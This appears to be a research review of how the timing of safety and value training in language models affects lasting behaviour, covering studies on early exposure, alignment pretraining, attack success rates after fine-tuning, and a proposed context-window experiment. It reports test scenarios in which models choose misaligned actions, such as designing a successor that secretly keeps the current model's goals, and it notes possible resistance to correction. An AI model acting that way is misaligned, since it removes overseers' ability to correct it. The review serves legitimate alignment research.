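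Alternating between two kinds of training data helps a network retain what it learned from both, as long as the alternation continues. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing in data early still helps after the mixing stops. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on music texts until the models stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some models had already seen some or all of the music texts once during pretraining, mixed in with the web text.

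The models predicted music texts about equally well before the chemistry training, but afterwards the models with early exposure had forgotten less.

The models with early exposure had also seen the music texts more often. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues therefore gave every model exactly one pass through the music texts and varied how much of that pass came during pretraining. Showing the models more of the texts during pretraining made them worse at music before the chemistry training but better after it. They conclude that the best plan uses both stages. Early exposure also helped when they replaced the music or chemistry texts with examples of following instructions, and when they used models with a billion weights. They did not test reinforcement learning as the later stage.

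Their explanation uses a two-layer linear network much like the one Saxe and colleagues analysed. Some features of the data matter to every task, while others matter only to music. A feature with zero strength in this network stays at zero. Without early exposure to music, pretraining never develops the music features, so the network can later improve at music only by altering shared ones. Chemistry training then overwrites those changes. With early exposure, the network builds separate music features, which chemistry texts don't alter.

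A small amount of early data can be enough for a network to learn a feature. If a music feature has strength $\beta$ in the music texts, and these texts make up a share $\alpha$ of pretraining, its effective strength is $\alpha\beta$. With $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, for example, the effective strength is 0.2, which may be enough. The effect should be weaker in real networks, because their features are rarely at exactly zero.

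Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tested early exposure on a larger scale, using models with a billion weights and 200 billion tokens of pretraining. They mixed a small collection of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs into the pretraining data, then fine-tuned each model on the same collection. Early exposure lowered the final prediction error on the specialized texts by 0.8% to 2.0%, and the models lost less of their general knowledge during fine-tuning. On proofs, the model with early exposure outperformed one three times its size that was not trained on proofs until fine-tuning. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into the fine-tuning data did not make up for the lack of early exposure.

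Starting early did not always help. With a collection of only 3 million tokens, even a share of 0.1% means

$$\frac{0.001 \times 200\ \text{billion}}{3\ \text{million}} \approx 67$$

repetitions over the course of pretraining, and the model begins to memorize the texts. For a collection of 30 million tokens, introducing it in the last tenth of pretraining worked better than introducing it at the start. A developer with only a small set of texts about values could face the same problem and would need either to write more of them or to start later.

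### Returning to pretraining tendencies

Early exposure may also matter because fine-tuning can easily undo whatever comes last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that a model behaves like springs joined end to end, one for each set of training data. Larger sets are stiffer springs. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each set changes in inverse proportion to the set's size:

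$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}|\,\Delta_{\text{align}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of a data set and $\Delta$ is how far the model's predictions move away from that data. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the data that taught the model to behave well, the good behaviour should change 10,000 times as much as what the model learned in pretraining.

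In the first of two tests, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during its training as an assistant, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers led to a lower training error than the reverse in every comparison, across three models and three data sets, although some differences were tiny.

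Ji and colleagues next fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. The models trained on the most safe or positive examples performed best at first, but their performance fell fastest and ended up worse than that of the others. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The researchers describe this as the model springing back.

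A faster fall can happen without a spring-like pull back to earlier behaviour. A model that gives unsafe answers a very low probability makes larger errors on unsafe examples, so gradient descent changes it more. That would not explain why such models ended up worse, so the worse final result is better evidence for Ji and colleagues' account than the faster fall. But unsafe examples also teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the test does not cleanly separate a return to old tendencies from learning new ones.

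The theory also doesn't account for the order of training. It treats the model as if it had learned all its data sets together, so only their sizes matter. Pretraining is both the first stage and by far the largest, so the persistence of what a model learns in it does not show that early lessons last because they are early. Feng and colleagues' experiment with a single pass through the music texts is better evidence for an effect of timing, because every model was trained on the same amount of music.

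### What decides whether the early lesson survives

A simplified case shows how the amount of later data, the learning rate and conflict between lessons combine. Suppose early training sets a weight to $w_A$, while later data favour $w_B$ and produce an error of $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w-w_B)^2$. The number $h$ measures how much the weight matters to the later data. After $n$ updates at learning rate $\eta$, the weight's distance from $w_B$ is

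$$w_n - w_B = (1-\eta h)^n\,(w_A - w_B).$$

If $\eta h = 0.001$, 37% of the original difference remains after 1,000 updates. With ten times as many updates, or a learning rate ten times higher, less than 0.01% remains. If the loss on the later data does not depend on the weight, $h$ is zero and the weight keeps its early value however long training continues. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the same, there is no difference to remove.

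The experiments mostly fit this picture. In Constantinescu and colleagues' study, the second language was as large as the first and needed many of the same weights, so it replaced the first. In Ash and Adams's study, the networks that performed as well as ones trained from scratch had moved far from their early weights. Early training on music survived better in Feng and colleagues' study, perhaps because the network rarely needed the features it had learned from music to process chemistry texts.

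However, the formula assumes a single valley, where enough conflicting data will always override early training. Early training on blurred pictures did lasting damage even though 160 passes of sharp pictures followed, which suggests that small steps could not move the network from the solution it had reached to a better one. Early training can therefore have a permanent effect either by building something that later data don't change or by leading the network into a region it cannot easily leave. Only the first is much use to a developer who wants a particular lesson to last, because the second can just as easily preserve a mistake.

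Developers can also protect a lesson by repeating it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. Afterward, the share of direct harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, even in models whose value training had begun at the start of pretraining. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the share stayed at about 2%. A developer who controls all later training can therefore rely on repetition. Lasting effects of early training matter more when the developer releases the weights, because other people can then fine-tune the model without repeating the safety examples.

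## Does the timing of value training change a model's behaviour?

In 2026, three groups of researchers trained language models from scratch and varied when they added lessons about safety or values to the training text. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the groups gave their models different amounts of teaching and tested them for different things. One group's models were often safest when the lessons started partway through training. Another group's models made better choices when the lessons ran from the beginning. In the third experiment, a small dose at the very end produced most of the effect.

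### Starting partway through

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. To create safety lessons, they had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to explain the danger and turn the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request. In some runs, a tag also marked harmful text. The lessons began at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Before the lessons began, models were trained only on text that was already harmless without rewriting.

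The main measure was the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Under ordinary sampling, where the program draws each token from the ten most likely ones, the safest models were those whose value training began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. This held both straight after pretraining and after training as assistants. The researchers then trained the assistants on school mathematics to test how well they would keep refusing harmful requests, and starting at 20% worked best.

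Safety-guided decoding, which generates ten continuations and discards the five that the model rates most likely to lead to the harm tag, mostly worked better when value training started earlier. Models that had seen the tag from the beginning were the safest, probably because the method depends on how well a model recognizes harmful text. A simple classifier could also separate harmful from safe text most cleanly using these models' internal activity. But against attacks tailored to each model, guided decoding worked much better in models whose value training had started at the 20% or 60% mark.

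Sam and colleagues suggest that very early lessons compete with learning the language, so the model picks up shallow cues for what counts as unsafe. A model that already has stable concepts could connect the lessons to them. They did not test this explanation, which resembles Wheaton's argument that understanding should come before goals.

A later start also means fewer lessons. If the lessons made up the same share of the text once they began, a model that started them 60% of the way through pretraining saw only 40% as many as one that started at 0%. The later starts still did well, so more lessons are not always better. But an intermediate number of lessons could be best, in which case the timing might not matter. Training another model on the same reduced number of lessons, spread over all of pretraining, would separate the effect of timing from the effect of the number of lessons.

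Early lessons did not seem to hold back the models' other abilities. Average scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning were 37.2% when the lessons began at the start of training, 36.7% when they began 20% of the way through and 35.6% when they began 60% of the way through. The largest difference was on trivia questions, where the scores were 12.7%, 10.0% and 5.8%, respectively.

### The same lessons throughout or at the end

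Minder and colleagues gave their early and late models the same lessons, which makes the effect of timing easier to judge. To put into practice Aydin and colleagues' proposal for raising a model, they used a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and power. A language model then wrote first-person comments on about 51 million documents, a tenth of the total, in the voice of an assistant that holds these values. Half of the annotated text came from harmful documents and half from harmless ones. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training text.

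One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another only in the final stage, and a third at both times. Two comparison models were trained without the comments, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the voice of the comments.

One test had 678 questions, each with four plausible actions, only one of which followed the constitution. For example, a town wants more households to compost their food scraps. The correct answer is to publish figures on the waste this saves and let people decide. The wrong answers rely on shame, a gift that creates a sense of debt, or automatic enrolment. The larger of two experiments used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens. The model trained with the comments throughout scored 66.7%, and the model trained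 without them scored 55.2%. Adding the comments only at the end made little difference.

Minder and colleagues also tested the models on dilemmas from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, which neither the comments nor the post-training covered. In many of these dilemmas, one or both actions are risky, for example because they involve deception. An audit found that only 43% of the original risk labels were clearly correct, so the researchers used only those labels. The model with comments throughout training chose risky actions about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments.

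In the smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, this lead was only about 4 points. On the hardest constitution questions, the lead grew from about 7 points to 14 from the smaller models to the larger ones. This might mean that early lessons become more valuable as models grow, but the larger models also had five times as much training text, and there was only one run of each kind. The smaller models may also have been too weak to show a difference, since the one without comments scored 26% on the constitution test, where guessing would give 25%.

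Comments at the end were enough, however, to make a model refuse harmful requests, and worked somewhat better for this than comments throughout. Raising the share of safety examples in post-training also made attacks succeed less often but hardly changed the scores on the constitution or the dilemmas. When the researchers disabled the models' refusals, the models with comments throughout kept their lead on both tests. A model's refusals and its broader priorities therefore seem to depend on different parts of its training.

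The benefit of the comments depended on the post-training that followed. Before post-training, the model with comments throughout was less than 3 points better on either test than the model without them. Afterwards, it was 11.5 points better on the constitution test and 18.2 points better on the dilemmas. When Minder and colleagues used the same post-training questions with ordinary answers, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared.

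Another experiment confirms that the final assistant drew on its pretraining. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with comments throughout still cited those articles about a fifth as often as usual, while the model without comments never cited them.

The late model was at a disadvantage, however, because in its final stage it was trained to predict only the comments, not ordinary text, while the learning rate fell to zero. The early model was trained to predict both together. Some of its advantage may therefore come from this mixing rather than from starting sooner. A fairer comparison would train the late model on comments mixed with ordinary text, at a higher learning rate.

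The early lessons may also have made the model harder to correct. In the category of dilemmas about resisting human attempts to change an AI system's behaviour or goals, the model without comments made the fewest risky choices. Some categories contain only a few dozen dilemmas, so this could be chance, but it is worth checking for anyone who wants controllable values.

### A small dose in the last billion tokens

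The strongest evidence for late teaching comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, which describes models with 6.9 billion weights trained on about 550 billion tokens. The lessons were fictional news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and other documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. In the test, a model chose between two actions, such as designing a successor that follows the developers' specification or one that secretly preserves the current model's own goals.

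Some models trained on the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, and others only during midtraining, the last 50 billion tokens. A third version finished ordinary midtraining and then trained on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents.

| When the model read the documents | Tokens of documents | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
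|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Extra billion tokens only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Before post-training, the late documents worked better than documents throughout, although there were only a eleventh as many. After post-training, the model that had read them throughout did best. Reading them only in midtraining gave about half of its improvement:

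$$\frac{34.9 - 24.2}{34.9 - 13.2} \approx 0.49$$

The same calculation gives 0.91 for the extra billion tokens. Timing alone doesn't explain these results, because the documents added last held up much better than those added in midtraining. Concentration may also matter, since the documents made up about 1% of the text in midtraining and half in the extra stage.

Late teaching was nearly as good as teaching throughout when the researchers told the finished assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. With this instruction, misaligned choices fell to 9.3% for the model trained on the documents throughout, 13.8% for the one trained on them only in midtraining and 9.4% for the one given the extra billion tokens. The model never trained on the documents still made misaligned choices 33.5% of the time.

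Post-training made all three taught models worse. The researchers think this happened because the safety examples in post-training were about people misusing AI, while the documents were about AI systems misbehaving on their own. Minder and colleagues similarly found that a mismatch between pretraining and post-training reduces the benefit of early lessons.

The documents closely matched the test, as the models could learn from about 2,800 documents about similar situations for each of 2,671 questions. But the models also improved on 1,503 other questions without such documents. After post-training, the untaught model made misaligned choices on these 29.2% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the model given documents throughout and 12.6% for the one given the extra billion tokens. The models had therefore learned more than individual answers, though both sets of questions came from writing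 about AI safety. Fiction about kind and loyal AI characters helped much less, perhaps because it had less to do with such choices.

### Why the results differ

The experiments define "late" very differently, as the table shows.

| | Sam and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | *Alignment Pretraining* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.7 billion | 1.7 and 3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Training tokens | 600 billion | 100 and 500 billion | about 550 billion |
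| Latest start | after 60% of training | final stage of pretraining | last 0.2% of training |
| Amount of teaching | less with later starts | same for early and late | 11 times as much throughout |
| Main measures | harmful requests | constitution, dilemmas, harmful requests | AI dilemmas |

Sam and colleagues' success with a start at 20% or 60% doesn't conflict with the poor results Minder and colleagues got from comments in the final stage, because even the latest start in Sam and colleagues' experiment left 240 billion tokens of training. Minder and colleagues did not try starting at 20%, which might have beaten both of their versions. A model could benefit from learning some language first and still need the lessons for most of its training.

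The two experiments with dilemmas are harder to reconcile, because late teaching failed in one and worked well in the other. The most likely explanation is how closely the training material resembled the test. *Alignment Pretraining* used documents about AI systems in similar dilemmas, while Minder and colleagues used comments about ordinary web pages. Late teaching may be enough for the situations it covers, but a model may need to see a value in many settings before it applies that value to new ones. Researchers could test this by training each group's models on the other group's material. The difference in model size could also matter.

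Testing a model straight after pretraining can be misleading, and a developer who chose a training schedule this way could easily pick the wrong one. Minder and colleagues' early lessons had little visible effect until post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding documents late looked better than adding them throughout, until post-training reversed the order. Sam and colleagues also found the clearest differences after further training.

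A common problem in this research is that models get unequal amounts of teaching at the stages being compared. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares teaching a model compassion for animals in midtraining and in instruction training. Midtraining used 5.12 million relevant tokens, but instruction training used only 0.19 million. The paper therefore presents its result as a comparison of two complete procedures, which does not isolate the effect of data structure.

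In all three larger experiments, the models that started lessons early kept getting them until the end of pretraining. Their success is good evidence for teaching values throughout pretraining, but weaker evidence that the first lessons have a special effect, as a critical period would require. Training a model that gets all its lessons in the first third of pretraining would test this directly.

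The experiments also left out the large-scale reinforcement learning that makes current models good at long tasks, so they don't settle whether a model's values come mainly from the training that builds its abilities.

### Withholding knowledge of harm

Sam and colleagues' delayed start is a mild form of staged capability exposure, because the model isn't trained on text about harmful subjects until safety training begins. Straight after pretraining, the model trained only on harmless text throughout was the least safe under ordinary sampling, perhaps because it had learned too little about harm to recognize a harmful request.

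*Alignment Pretraining* found a similar result. Some models were trained from start to finish on data that included documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, these models made misaligned choices 50.8% of the time, more than the untreated model. After post-training, they did so only 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the untreated model. This may be because post-training can more easily suppress bad behaviour that the model already represents clearly. Models given the bad examples only in midtraining or later ended up worse than the untreated model, making misaligned choices about 45% of the time.

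A model may also infer what its developers have withheld. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and trained small models on it. The models were allowed to say what a drug does but had to refuse to name one that causes a given harm. The researchers removed every statement that went from a harm to its cause. The models could still infer the answers from statements in the other direction, and attacks obtained them 31% of the time, or 43% after further harmless training. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero but also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73% to 54%.

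Li and colleagues got better results by teaching the model to judge its own text. They inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every few sentences of the training text. In the artificial world, this reduced the two attack success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and the model answered 75% of legitimate questions correctly.

Li and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real text. Models that practised these verdicts in both pretraining and post-training detected 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for models that started in post-training. The models that started earlier also raised slightly more false alarms. The gap narrowed in larger models, up to 4 billion weights, so the researchers suggest that practice during a later part of pretraining might be enough. They did not test this, and the models that started in pretraining also had far more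 practice.

Early practice did not make the behaviour permanent, and the protection depended on the developer keeping control of the model. When outsiders could fine-tune the model on harmful examples without any safeguards, attack success rose from 7% to 79.5%.

### Easy cases before hard ones

Order can also matter within post-training. Kumar, Smith and Yadav tested this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026) using *direct preference optimization*, which gives a model pairs of answers and trains it to make the safe one more probable relative to the unsafe one. A saved copy of the model serves as a reference to keep it from moving too far from where it started. They used versions of three open models, with 8 or 9 billion weights, that no longer had their original safety training.

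They measured how easy each pair was by comparing it with the answer the model gave before the new training:

$$m = \cos(a, s) - \cos(a, u)$$

Here $a$, $s$ and $u$ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the model's own answer, the safe answer and the unsafe answer. If the model's answer has similarity 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, $m$ is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy. If the similarities are swapped, $m$ is −0.3 and the pair is hard.

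Training had three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Within each stage, the program drew examples from a pool that began with the easiest pairs and grew, quickly at first and then more slowly. After each stage, the newly trained model became the reference model for the next one. Kumar and colleagues compared this schedule with simpler ones, using three runs of each. The table averages the results over the three models and three collections of harmful requests.

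| Order of the training pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Random | 23.5% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Growing pool, easy to hard | 13.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1% |
| Three stages, growing pool within each | 9.9% |

The full method also reduced the average attack success rate from 37.4% to 20.9%, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests. Ordering the pairs accounts for only part of the benefit, because the growing pool worked much better than a fixed order. A growing pool repeats easy pairs more often than hard ones, so the extra practice may have helped. None of the five schedules grew the pool in random order, which worked as well as easy-to-hard order in Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur's image experiments.

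The benefit grew with model size. In single runs on three sizes of the same model, staging reduced harmful answers by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion weights, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. Training in random order became less effective as the models grew, while staging worked about equally well at every size. These tests measured refusals, which Minder and colleagues found easier to change late in training than broader priorities.

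### An experiment that limits the learner

All these studies move, add or reorder data, and none tests the effect of limiting the model's capacity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the context window grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens in midtraining, but it grew in every model, so the comparison can't show whether a short window affects values. The results for models of different sizes can't show the effect of starting small either, because none of the models grew during training.

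A direct test would vary both the early limit and the timing of the lessons. It could use Minder and colleagues' comments with models of 3 billion weights and a final window of 2,048 tokens. The limited models would start with a window of 128 tokens, long enough to hold a typical comment and the few sentences before it. The window would stay at that length for the first 30% of training, then grow gradually to full length by 40%.

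| Model | Window in the first 30% of training | When the model reads the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, early lessons | 128 tokens | first 30% |
| Full, early lessons | 2,048 tokens | first 30% |
| Limited, late lessons | 128 tokens | last 30% |
| Full, late lessons | 2,048 tokens | last 30% |

All four models would read the same text and comments the same number of times, with the comments always mixed into ordinary text. The researchers would also keep unrelated documents separate for every model, because much of the benefit of growing windows in Zhu and colleagues' experiments came from hiding irrelevant text. Early and late lessons would need the same average learning rate, or the researchers would also be testing the size of the training steps.

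A short window might improve a model's values simply by making it better at language. To remove this effect, researchers would compare the benefit of the limit with early lessons to its benefit with late ones. If $V$ is the share of good choices, the effect of learning values under the limit is

$$E = (V_{\text{limited, early}} - V_{\text{full, early}}) - (V_{\text{limited, late}} - V_{\text{full, late}}).$$

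If the limit improves choices by 6 percentage points when the values are taught early and by 4 when they are taught late, only 2 points come from learning the values while limited.

Two more models would help explain a positive result. One would have a full window, but its early comments would come with only the text that a limited model could see. If it did as well as the limited model with early lessons, developers could get the same benefit by editing the data. The other would get both the short window and the lessons in the middle of training. If it did equally well, the limit would not have to come early.

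All the models would then receive the same post-training on text written in the voice of the comments, followed by reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. Researchers would test the models before and after each stage and check that they had similar abilities. The tests should cover refusals, unfamiliar dilemmas, willingness to accept correction, and cases where a crude rule conflicts with the real value, such as a true statement that misleads. If a limited model learns only the crude rule, as Elman's network learned OR instead of XOR, it will do well on simple questions about honesty but fail these cases.

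The test needs repeated runs, because Minder and colleagues and *Alignment Pretraining* each had only one pretraining run per condition. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\Delta$, the number of runs of each of the four main models is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{32\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. If $\sigma$ is 2 percentage points and the smallest effect of interest is 4, the experiment needs eight runs of each model, or 32 in total. Minder and colleagues used about 6,300 hours of processor time for each large pretraining run, so the main comparison would take about 200,000. At the price of $1.75 an hour that *Alignment Pretraining* assumes, this would cost about $350,000 before post-training. Their smaller runs needed only 790 hours, but they showed so little difference in risky choices that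 a negative result would be hard to interpret.

A limited context window is easy to test, but tools and long-term planning matter more for safety. Researchers could use the same four-way comparison during reinforcement learning. Half the models would start with short tasks and no tools, and half would have long tasks and tools from the start. In each half, some models would get value training early, and the others would get it only after every model has tools. If learning values before gaining these abilities has a lasting effect, early value training should help the restricted models more than the others, and that difference should remain after all the models have trained on the same long tasks.
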